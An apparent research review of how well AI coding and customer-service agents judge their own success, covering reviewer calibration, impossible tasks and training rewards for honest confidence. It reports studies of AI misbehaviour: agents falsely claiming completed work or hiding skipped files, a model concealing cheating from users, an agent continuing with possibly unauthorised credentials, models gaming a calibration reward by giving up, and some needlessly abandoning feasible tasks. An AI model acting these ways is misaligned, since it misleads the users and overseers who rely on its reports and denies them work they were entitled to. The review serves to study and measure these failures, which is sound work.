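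GPT lowered its ratings of successful and failed patches alike. Gemini and Claude lowered their ratings of failed patches more than those of successful ones, and their AUROC rose. The researchers interpret this as a real gain in information for those two models, but the differences between the drops are not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The result is promising, but confirming it would take more than 100 tasks.

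For GPT, Platt scaling did better than the bug-finding prompt. This simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01. It will probably be less accurate on new tasks, especially if they are harder or easier than the ones it was fitted on. But it costs almost nothing, while the bug-finding review took nearly twice as many steps as the standard one and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

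Neither method made GPT better at picking out the patches that worked. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found the same limit in four small open-source coding models. They measured confidence mainly from the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Recalibration made these scores match the pass rates much better, but the corrected scores then predicted little beyond each benchmark's average pass rate. They also tried 17 measures of uncertainty on two sets of short programming problems, and none had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model.

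### Letting a reviewer accept patches automatically

Suppose a company lets the reviewer accept any patch that it rates at 0.7 or above, and no person looks at those patches again. The three models solved 28% of the tasks on average, so 72 of every 100 patches don't work. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, the standard review gave 0.7 or more to 72% of the failed patches (that the two figures match is a coincidence). The number of bad patches that the company accepts is therefore

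72 × 0.72 ≈ 52.

With the bug-finding review, the share of failed patches rated that highly fell to 45%, so the number is

72 × 0.45 ≈ 32.

For every 100 patches reviewed, the bug-finding review stops about 20 more bad patches and costs $29 more at the study's prices, or roughly $1.50 for each extra bad patch stopped. That is cheap compared with paying a programmer to track down the fault later, although the review may also reject some patches that work.

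It still isn't good enough to replace a person. If the company accepted all 100 patches without review, 28 would work. Standard review would accept 80 patches, and even if those included all 28 working ones, only 35% would work. Bug-finding review would accept 60, of which at most a little under half would work.

If GPT's estimates as a reviewer were recalibrated, they would have to average about 35%, and with an AUROC of 0.58, most would have to stay close to that. Few if any would reach 0.7, so nearly every patch would go to a person. This would save almost no labour, but it is the right outcome for a reviewer that can barely tell good patches from bad ones.

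Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimates from before and after the attempt. Using the lower estimate reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, still slightly worse than the bug-finding review. Using the higher one gave GPT an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study, but increased its overconfidence. They suggest using the estimate from before the attempt to decide which tasks to give an agent and the bug-finding review to decide whether to accept its work, though nobody has tested this combination yet.

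Agreement between models is also a weak safeguard. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding review, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were right. Models that all tend to predict success will agree most of the time whatever the task, so their agreement carries little information.

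### Why confidence fell here and rose elsewhere

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17% between the first and last checks on work in progress. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, every Claude Sonnet model became more confident as it worked. The researchers asked different agents, gave them different information and used different tasks, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

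Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent after each of its actions, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an assessor that had taken none of the actions and only read about them. There is good evidence that this difference matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate the same code as more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents it in a new one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have committed to, but its experiments did not test that explanation.

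The working agent could also run commands and watch errors disappear, which it may have taken as evidence of progress even when the underlying fix was wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that wrote code to carry out business tasks. The software raised an error when the agent used a wrong field name, but not when it made a poor business decision, and the agent almost always reported success. Barkan and colleagues may have reassured their agent somewhat by telling it in the instructions that its 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, though they also warned it that the task might be impossible.

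Kaddour and colleagues' assessor, by contrast, saw an unfinished repair, was told to consider signs of confusion, and couldn't run anything to check the code. The estimates from the finished patches suggest that much of the pessimism came from these conditions. When a reviewer saw the completed patch, Claude's average estimate rose from 17% back to 61%, although the success rate was 27% throughout. That reviewer didn't see the record of the work, so its estimate may have been higher because the finished code looked convincing, or just because the worker's false starts were hidden.

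The tasks and models differed as well. Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified and did not test Claude Opus 4.5. SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes, which may produce longer records with more failed steps and so give an assessor more reasons for doubt. Researchers would have to vary one difference at a time to find out how much each matters, for example by questioning both the worker and a separate assessor at the same step of the same attempt.

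The two experiments agree more closely that changes in confidence during a task are of little use for predicting success. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's estimates even dropped a little further on tasks it solved (by 46 points) than on tasks it failed (by 38). Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the three checks. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment also got worse at separating successes from failures late in the task, even though their confidence was rising.

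Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But for Claude, an overseer who stopped attempts whenever confidence dropped sharply would have been at least as likely to stop an attempt that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

### Whether a reviewer on the same model is judging itself

Kaddour and colleagues' assessors never did the work they were judging, so their estimates may not be self-assessments. The estimate made before the attempt is closer to one, because the model predicts what an agent running on that same model can do, which is what a user wants to know before handing over a task. Reviewing a finished patch is closer to checking a colleague's work, even though the same model wrote the patch.

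The label matters mainly because it suggests that a model knows something about itself that others don't. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who reads her temperature on a thermometer and correctly reports that she has a fever. Her report is about herself, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. The paper proposes calling a process introspection only if it reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This definition concerns internal states, not coding ability, but any model can read a patch, much as anyone could read the thermometer.

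Evidence that models have such private knowledge is mixed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. On ordinary sets of questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage, partly because the models were right and wrong about the same questions 75 to 80% of the time. When the researchers tested only questions on which two models differed, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

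*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of other models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted how that model would behave better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that gave the same answers.

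None of those comparisons used long software tasks. Outsiders can predict some of the results on such tasks without asking the agents anything. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) did so with a statistical model that estimated each task's difficulty from the task's materials and each agent's ability from its language model and scaffold, then used these estimates to predict success on unseen tasks.

In their one comparison between models, on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. The researchers describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini, but GPT also solved more of the 100 tasks, so its patches may have been better. Both models were overconfident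 about both sets of patches, so favouritism towards their own work can't explain the overconfidence. A company that uses a different developer's model as a reviewer should expect inflated ratings from that model too.

This comparison also covered only finished patches. Isolating self-knowledge would require an experiment in which each model predicts the other models' results as well as its own before any of them attempts the tasks.

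## Agents given tasks that cannot be completed

The coding tasks in the experiments described so far all had solutions, even if a given agent couldn't find them. Users also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, for example because a file is missing or two requirements contradict each other. The agent should then stop and report the obstacle, which is called warranted abstention. This takes more than self-knowledge, because an agent can notice an obstacle and carry on anyway.

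Impossible tasks also make false claims easy to catch. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that these tasks have no valid solution, so any success an agent reports must come from a shortcut.

### Blocked tasks and feasible controls

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered feasible tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a computer's command line, and the retail part of tau2-bench, where agents serve a shop's simulated customers. They kept the original tasks as controls to catch agents that refuse work they could do.

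Some of the altered tasks are infeasible from the start, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others are ambiguous, with requirements that conflict or leave too much open. The rest are traps, which look fine until the agent begins. In one retail trap, the order and the customer don't match, and the agent finds this out only by reading the records.

The researchers separate three abilities, which they call know, act and hold. Knowing is judging correctly whether the task is feasible, acting is doing what that judgment calls for, and holding is keeping a sound judgment when someone questions it and revising a bad one. Feasibility here is a property of the task, so an agent can be right to attempt a feasible task and still fail.

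An agent gets full credit on a blocked task only if it identifies the obstacle, makes up no result, formally abandons the task for the right reason, and does all this itself. The last condition mattered when the researchers tried a scaffold that could file the notice of abandonment for the agent. Of 64 blocked tasks, 53 ended with a valid notice, and the scaffold had written every one. Scoring based only on the notice would have given the agent 83%, although it had earned no credit.

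### Recognising an obstacle and stopping

All the main experiments used GPT-5.5. In a baseline run on 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, the model identified the obstacle in 54 (84%) but earned full credit in only 26 (41%).

An agent that stops but gives the wrong reason also loses credit, so the 44-point gap doesn't mean that the agent knowingly continued in 44% of tasks. The gap also varies with the set-up, and was 22 points in a separate run that used the starting scaffold of one of the later searches. Even so, the agent often identified the obstacle without responding properly.

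The study can't show whether other models do better. In exploratory runs by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's estimates of feasibility had a Brier score of 0.35 on one set of tasks, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14, but they didn't test the two models under matched conditions.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They ran two searches for a better scaffold, each lasting eight rounds. In each round, a second GPT-5.5 agent read the records of earlier runs and proposed three revised scaffolds, and the researchers kept whichever scaffold scored highest. One search rewarded only full credit on blocked tasks, while the other gave equal weight to each blocked task handled correctly and each feasible task solved.

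| Score on the tasks used in the search | Rewarding abstention alone | Rewarding both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench, blocked tasks | 45% → 94% | 53% → 77% |
| Terminal-Bench, feasible tasks | not part of the search | 56% → 72% |
| Retail, blocked tasks | 42% → 61% | 41% → 52% |
| Retail, feasible tasks | not part of the search | 41% → 63% |

These gains are probably inflated. The researchers chose each winner from many candidates after one run per task, so luck will have helped the winners. They also report scores on the same tasks they used to choose the winners.

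The gains mostly disappeared on 64 new retail tasks, half of them blocked. The scaffold from the abstention-only search handled 8 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly, the same as before the search, but solved only 9 of the 32 feasible tasks, down from 19 before the search. The scaffold from the two-sided search handled 10 blocked tasks correctly and solved 19 feasible ones. Two extra successes in single runs could easily be luck, so the main benefit of the second reward was preventing the drop in feasible tasks solved.

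In the shop, the agent rewarded for abstaining didn't wrongly abandon any of the 32 feasible tasks, though it failed more of them. On the feasible Terminal-Bench tasks kept out of the search, it wrongly gave up more often than the agent from the two-sided search (4.4% against 0.7%), but this accounts for less than half of the difference in tasks solved (56% against 64%).

The researchers also separately asked the agent for the probability that each new retail task was feasible. With the abstention-only scaffold, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.63 to 0.86, so the agent became much better at telling blocked tasks from feasible ones when asked. It still handled only 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, which is some of the clearest evidence in the study that better judgment does not always lead to better behaviour.

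Traps, where the agent meets an obstacle halfway through, were the hardest. Even on the search tasks, and counting a stop for any reason as correct, the two-sided scaffold correctly handled 44% of the Terminal-Bench traps, of which there were only nine, and 24% of the retail ones. On the new retail tasks, the original scaffold and both improved ones missed all 11 traps. Stopping may be harder once an agent has committed to a plan, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

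To test whether the agent's judgments hold, the researchers asked it once, in neutral words, to reconsider. On the retail tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgments and gave up only 2.5% of its right ones. The same request had no effect on Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent had failed to stop. The researchers did not press the agent repeatedly or try to mislead it.

### Naming the right tools and using others

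In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a milder kind of limit, the point at which a model needs a tool. Of their 1,076 tasks, 310 need tools throughout, 398 need none, such as translation, and 368 mix the two. In a mixed task, a user might ask for the capital of France and today's weather there. The model should know the capital but has to look up the weather.

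Each model first named the tools it would need, without being able to use any. In a separate run it could use the tools freely, and the researchers recorded which ones it used. They scored each list by its overlap with the correct list, dividing the number of tools that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. For example, an agent that needs only the weather tool but also runs a web search scores one half.

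The joint score is the harmonic mean of the score for naming tools (k) and the score for using them (a):

2ka/(k + a).

If k is 0.8 and a is 0.4, the joint score is their harmonic mean, 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. The ordinary average would be 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so a model can't make up for bad choices by describing good ones.

On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 scored 86% for naming tools and 37% for using them, for a joint score of 51%. GPT-5.5 named the right tools but used the wrong ones on 57% of these tasks, and did the reverse on only 1%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning more often used the right tools after naming the wrong ones (27%) than the reverse (13%). Most models without reasoning usually got both wrong.

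Reasoning helped more when the right action was to use a tool than when it was to use none. On tasks that required tools throughout, one Qwen3 model identified the tools it needed but failed to use them properly 44% of the time, compared with 4% for its reasoning version. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly identified that none were needed but used one anyway 42% of the time.

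A needless web search is much less serious than a made-up record, and Claude still completed 96% of those tasks. Li and colleagues also used language models to decide which tools each task required, and people checked a sample. Their results therefore support the general point that an agent's actions can differ from its stated judgments, but they provide little evidence about what an agent does when it can't complete a task.

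### Seeking help where it is needed

Agents take their limits into account to some extent. In a preliminary study for *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3 models science questions that they could answer directly or research on the web first. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right.

This large difference comes from the models' behaviour rather than their stated confidence. As with Kadavath and colleagues' results, it could partly reflect a general sense of which questions are hard. Some searches may also have misled the models into wrong answers.

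Searching often didn't help the models either. Ye and colleagues asked them what knowledge or skill they lacked and had a stronger model diagnose the same failures. On average, the models searched, correctly named what they were missing and still answered wrongly on about 14% of all questions. An agent that recognises its limit but can't use what it finds can still be useful if it admits that it failed.

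### Reports of work that was not done

*MCAIR* (2026) counts a report of completion as false if the agent hasn't done the task as required but its final report indicates that it has. An agent that fails and says so has reported faithfully.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. The tasks were feasible, and the files fitted within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results.

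By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of these incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the unread files. The table below shows the results for the eight proprietary models, with the last three columns given as shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Reviews left incomplete | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
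| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

(Gemini refused three of the five kinds of review, so its figures come from 40 runs rather than 100.)

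Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates are too high to apply to ordinary work. The researchers made the reviews long and demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

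Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same problem in customer service. Of the 9,876 tau2-bench conversations examined, 1,730 had failed according to the shop's, airline's or telephone company's records. In 616 of these, or 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

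The share of failures that involved false claims also varied by setting. It was 45% for the airline and 48% for the shop, but 3% for the telephone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false claims, but he had only one such setting, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

Figures from the developers' own tests vary widely. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 74% of its incomplete file reviews. The model may have learned to report visible failures without learning to check for work it skipped, because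 a failed test leaves an error message in the record and an unopened file doesn't.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 ordinary coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Making up research results was only one of the behaviors counted, so false reports alone must be rarer.

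### Three explanations for a false report

Sometimes the agent doesn't detect the failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page was still requesting 100 results at a time, so the change had no effect. Another agent said all its tasks were complete after its tests passed, but the tests didn't cover a case in which the code skipped a required step. Neither account gives evidence that the agent knew its report was wrong. Better tests would help in such cases, but urging the agent to be honest probably wouldn't.

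In other cases the agent detects the problem but continues. Many of GPT-5.5's failures on the blocked tasks may be of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a real example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. Continuing is a separate fault from lying, since an agent can continue and then report exactly what it did. A scaffold that makes the agent stop once it identifies an obstacle could help, provided it doesn't also stop feasible work.

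The third possibility is that the agent detects the problem and misreports it. The best evidence is a model's own reasoning, which can show that it detected the problem. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often omitted or played down its cheating strategies in summaries for users, even though it called them cheating in its private reasoning.

Most of the measured cases don't clearly fit one explanation. In the file reviews, the agent's context included a record of which files it had opened, but it may not have consulted that record before writing its report. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusions about intent. One test would be to ask the agent, after it has reported, to list the files it opened. A wrong list would suggest that it had lost track. A correct list would show that it could have told the truth, but wouldn't prove that it had the unopened files in mind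 when it wrote the report.

A model's reasoning text doesn't always show whether a false claim was a lie. Before making its false claims, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned that the action should have worked, but didn't check whether it had. This looks more like a failure to detect the problem than a lie, but a model that consistently avoids checking will mislead its users as often as one that lies.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports. Graders who can't see whether an agent did the work may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap, which would teach the agent to hide gaps. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report. Training would then contain no false reports to penalize, and they would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks.

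OpenAI blamed the first problem for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI says it reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, but in 94% of the file reviews they left incomplete, they still claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so training a model to admit that it can't do a task may not teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished.

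## Training a model to judge its own competence

The way developers score a model during training can make it overclaim and become overconfident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess when an exam question is too hard. On a test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing this way, so they want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks rather than add more tests for false answers.

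Much reinforcement learning uses the same scoring. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the share of questions it got wrong. A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would get the same three scores.

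### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then trained the model to state a confidence q after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from its reward. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears when q equals p, so a model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. Its average reward is then p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It still has no reason to abstain, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence. The same guess loses 0.63 on average if the model reports 90%.

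Some penalties for bad forecasts can encourage deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would lose about 0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing.

The Brier penalty improved the stated confidence a great deal and cost almost no accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
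| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The other six test sets contain questions the model had not trained on. On these, ordinary training made calibration worse, while training with the Brier penalty roughly halved the original calibration error. The penalty also improved discrimination, which corrections applied outside the model, such as Platt scaling, can't do. The resulting AUROC of 0.69 is still modest.

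### When the solver is also the assessor

This model states its confidence after answering, too late to help it decide whether to try. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. Because the same model makes the choice and the attempt, training it to choose can change which problems it can solve.

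Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems. Training teaches it to accept exactly those 80, but also leaves it able to solve only 10 of them. Its choices match the abilities it had before training, but it will now fail on 70 of the 80 problems it accepts.

To make the training labels, Yang and colleagues had the original model attempt each problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem "solve" if at least one attempt succeeded. For multiple-choice science questions they required three successes, because guesses succeed more often. They then compared four ways of training on these labels:

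- In label-only training, the model learns to output the correct choice and nothing else.
- In training on its own reasons, the original model first sees the label and writes a justification for it. The model then learns to produce the justification followed by the choice.
- In training on a teacher's reasons, a stronger model writes the justification.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and makes a choice, which earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Training starts with problems on which the model's choices vary from one try to the next, and then moves to the full set. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

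The first three methods are forms of supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to copy example outputs.

After training, the researchers had each model attempt the test problems five more times and scored its choices against these new results. Their main score, macro F1, gives equal weight to how well the model handles the problems it should solve and the ones it should delegate. For example, a model that can solve 56% of the problems but accepts all of them scores only 0.36. The researchers also compared the model's problem-solving before and after training. These are the averages over six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

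| Training | Mathematics, macro F1 | Mathematics, ability kept | Science, macro F1 | Science, ability kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Label only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Own reasons | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Teacher's reasons | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Label-only training badly damaged most of the models, and one kept only 2% of its mathematical ability. In one science run, the model matched the original labels more and more closely while its ability fell, much as in the invented example. On a test that used only the original labels, this would have looked like progress.

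Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage in mathematics and a small one in science, where it came first for three of the six models, tied for two and lost for one. Its advantage came only partly from preserving ability. The researchers also tried gentler versions of supervised training on two models, for example by mixing in ordinary problems. Some of these versions preserved nearly all the models' ability, but none scored above 0.75 in mathematics, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

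Supervised models could accept about the right share of problems and still choose badly. One of them accepted 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had accepted every problem. The same model trained with reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

However, the mathematics labels set a low standard for competence. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A model can therefore learn to accept problems it would usually fail on a single try, and most users will give it only one.

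### How far the skill carries over

The trained models were more cautious on harder problems they had not seen. On a separate set of competition mathematics problems, one model accepted 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest. Training on mathematics or science also helped with Python programming, where the best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

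Both models were still overconfident about programming. Before training, they had accepted every problem. After training on mathematics, the smaller model accepted 83% of the problems and solved 58%, and the larger one accepted 92% and solved 68%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned about themselves or only which problems are hard for language models in general, the question Kadavath and colleagues had raised about P(IK). They measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the trained models' choices still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32. With their own success rates held constant, their choices correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to them, or at least to the Qwen family, which doesn't include OLMoE.

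### Passing hard problems to a stronger model

A model that can identify which problems to delegate can run cheaply on a user's own computer and send only the hard ones to a large model elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tried this on mathematics, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the large model.

| | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 60% | 69% |
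| Random delegation, same number of calls | 65% | 72% |
| Delegation by the trained model | 73% | 80% |
| Large model alone | 86% | 86% |

The smaller of the two models closed half the gap to the large model, and the other closed nearly two thirds. Random delegation is the right comparison, because sending any problem to a much better model tends to help. Deciding whether to delegate took about half a second.

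A simpler method, which needs no training, is to ask the model for several answers and check whether they agree. On mathematics, it scored 0.78 with five answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, almost as good as the trained model's 0.80. But the model has to work through the problem five times first, so the method can't help it decide whether to start. An agent that has to change files or send emails often can't try five times.

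### Agents that search and agents that run code

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. In a pilot study for *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model either a web-search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool it had only read instructions for, and with a tool it had been trained to use.

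| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

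This is plausible, but the two tools were used on different kinds of question. The model's confidence in mathematics also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Running code had only a limited benefit, since the model was still nearly 90% confident in wrong answers. In Barkan and colleagues' longer tasks, where all the agents could run code, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

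Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with Damani and colleagues' reward and found that it could lower accuracy, which the earlier experiment had not shown. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94. On a set of unfamiliar questions, all three models they tested were less accurate than with ordinary training.

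The reward formula helps explain this. A model that accurately reports its chance of success, p, receives an average reward of p². Raising that chance on a hard question from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to its reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. The model loses very little by giving up on such a question and reporting zero confidence. A model that gives up on purpose can also predict its failure perfectly, so some of the very high AUROC may have come from lost ability.

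They therefore proposed a reward that always scores correct answers higher than wrong ones. A correct answer given with confidence q receives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one receives −β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. Every correct answer now receives at least 1, and no wrong answer receives more than 0. Honest confidence maximises the expected reward only if the two weights are equal, because unequal weights push confidence up or down.

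With this reward, the small model kept its accuracy (45.5%) and its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30, but it was still far too confident. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and mostly answered short questions, so larger agents on long tasks might respond differently to this training.

### Information that the self-report leaves out

Training might work partly because a model already contains information about its errors that it doesn't normally report. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information available to its self-assessment. Part of his evidence that these differ is a classifier that read a model's internal activity and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for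 the model's own judgment.

Those figures come from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), who trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether Mistral-7B-Instruct had answered trivia questions correctly. The probe worked best when it read the activity at the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. It scored 0.71 when it read the activity at the last word of the response. When the model judged its own answers, it scored 0.74 in a version that focused on the exact answer and 0.66 in the usual version. The gap was wider in mathematics, where the probe scored 0.92 and the model scored 0.60.

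The comparison slightly favors the probe, which learned from hundreds or thousands of marked answers while the model had no such practice. On tasks that needed different skills from their training tasks, probes did no better than methods that used only the model's output probabilities.

Later work has both supported and complicated the finding. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that used 30 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while a probe gave the same reasoning a 93% score for being wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), however, probes detected planted errors in a model's reasoning with an AUROC above 0.98 but performed at about chance when predicting whether those errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

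Closing the gap may also require less access to the model's internals than it seems. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most of the gap could be recovered from the scores the model gave to its possible outputs, and that the main fault was a misplaced threshold for calling an answer correct. Moving the threshold fixed this without reading internal activity. A misplaced threshold can't explain the difference between 0.85 and 0.74, though, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

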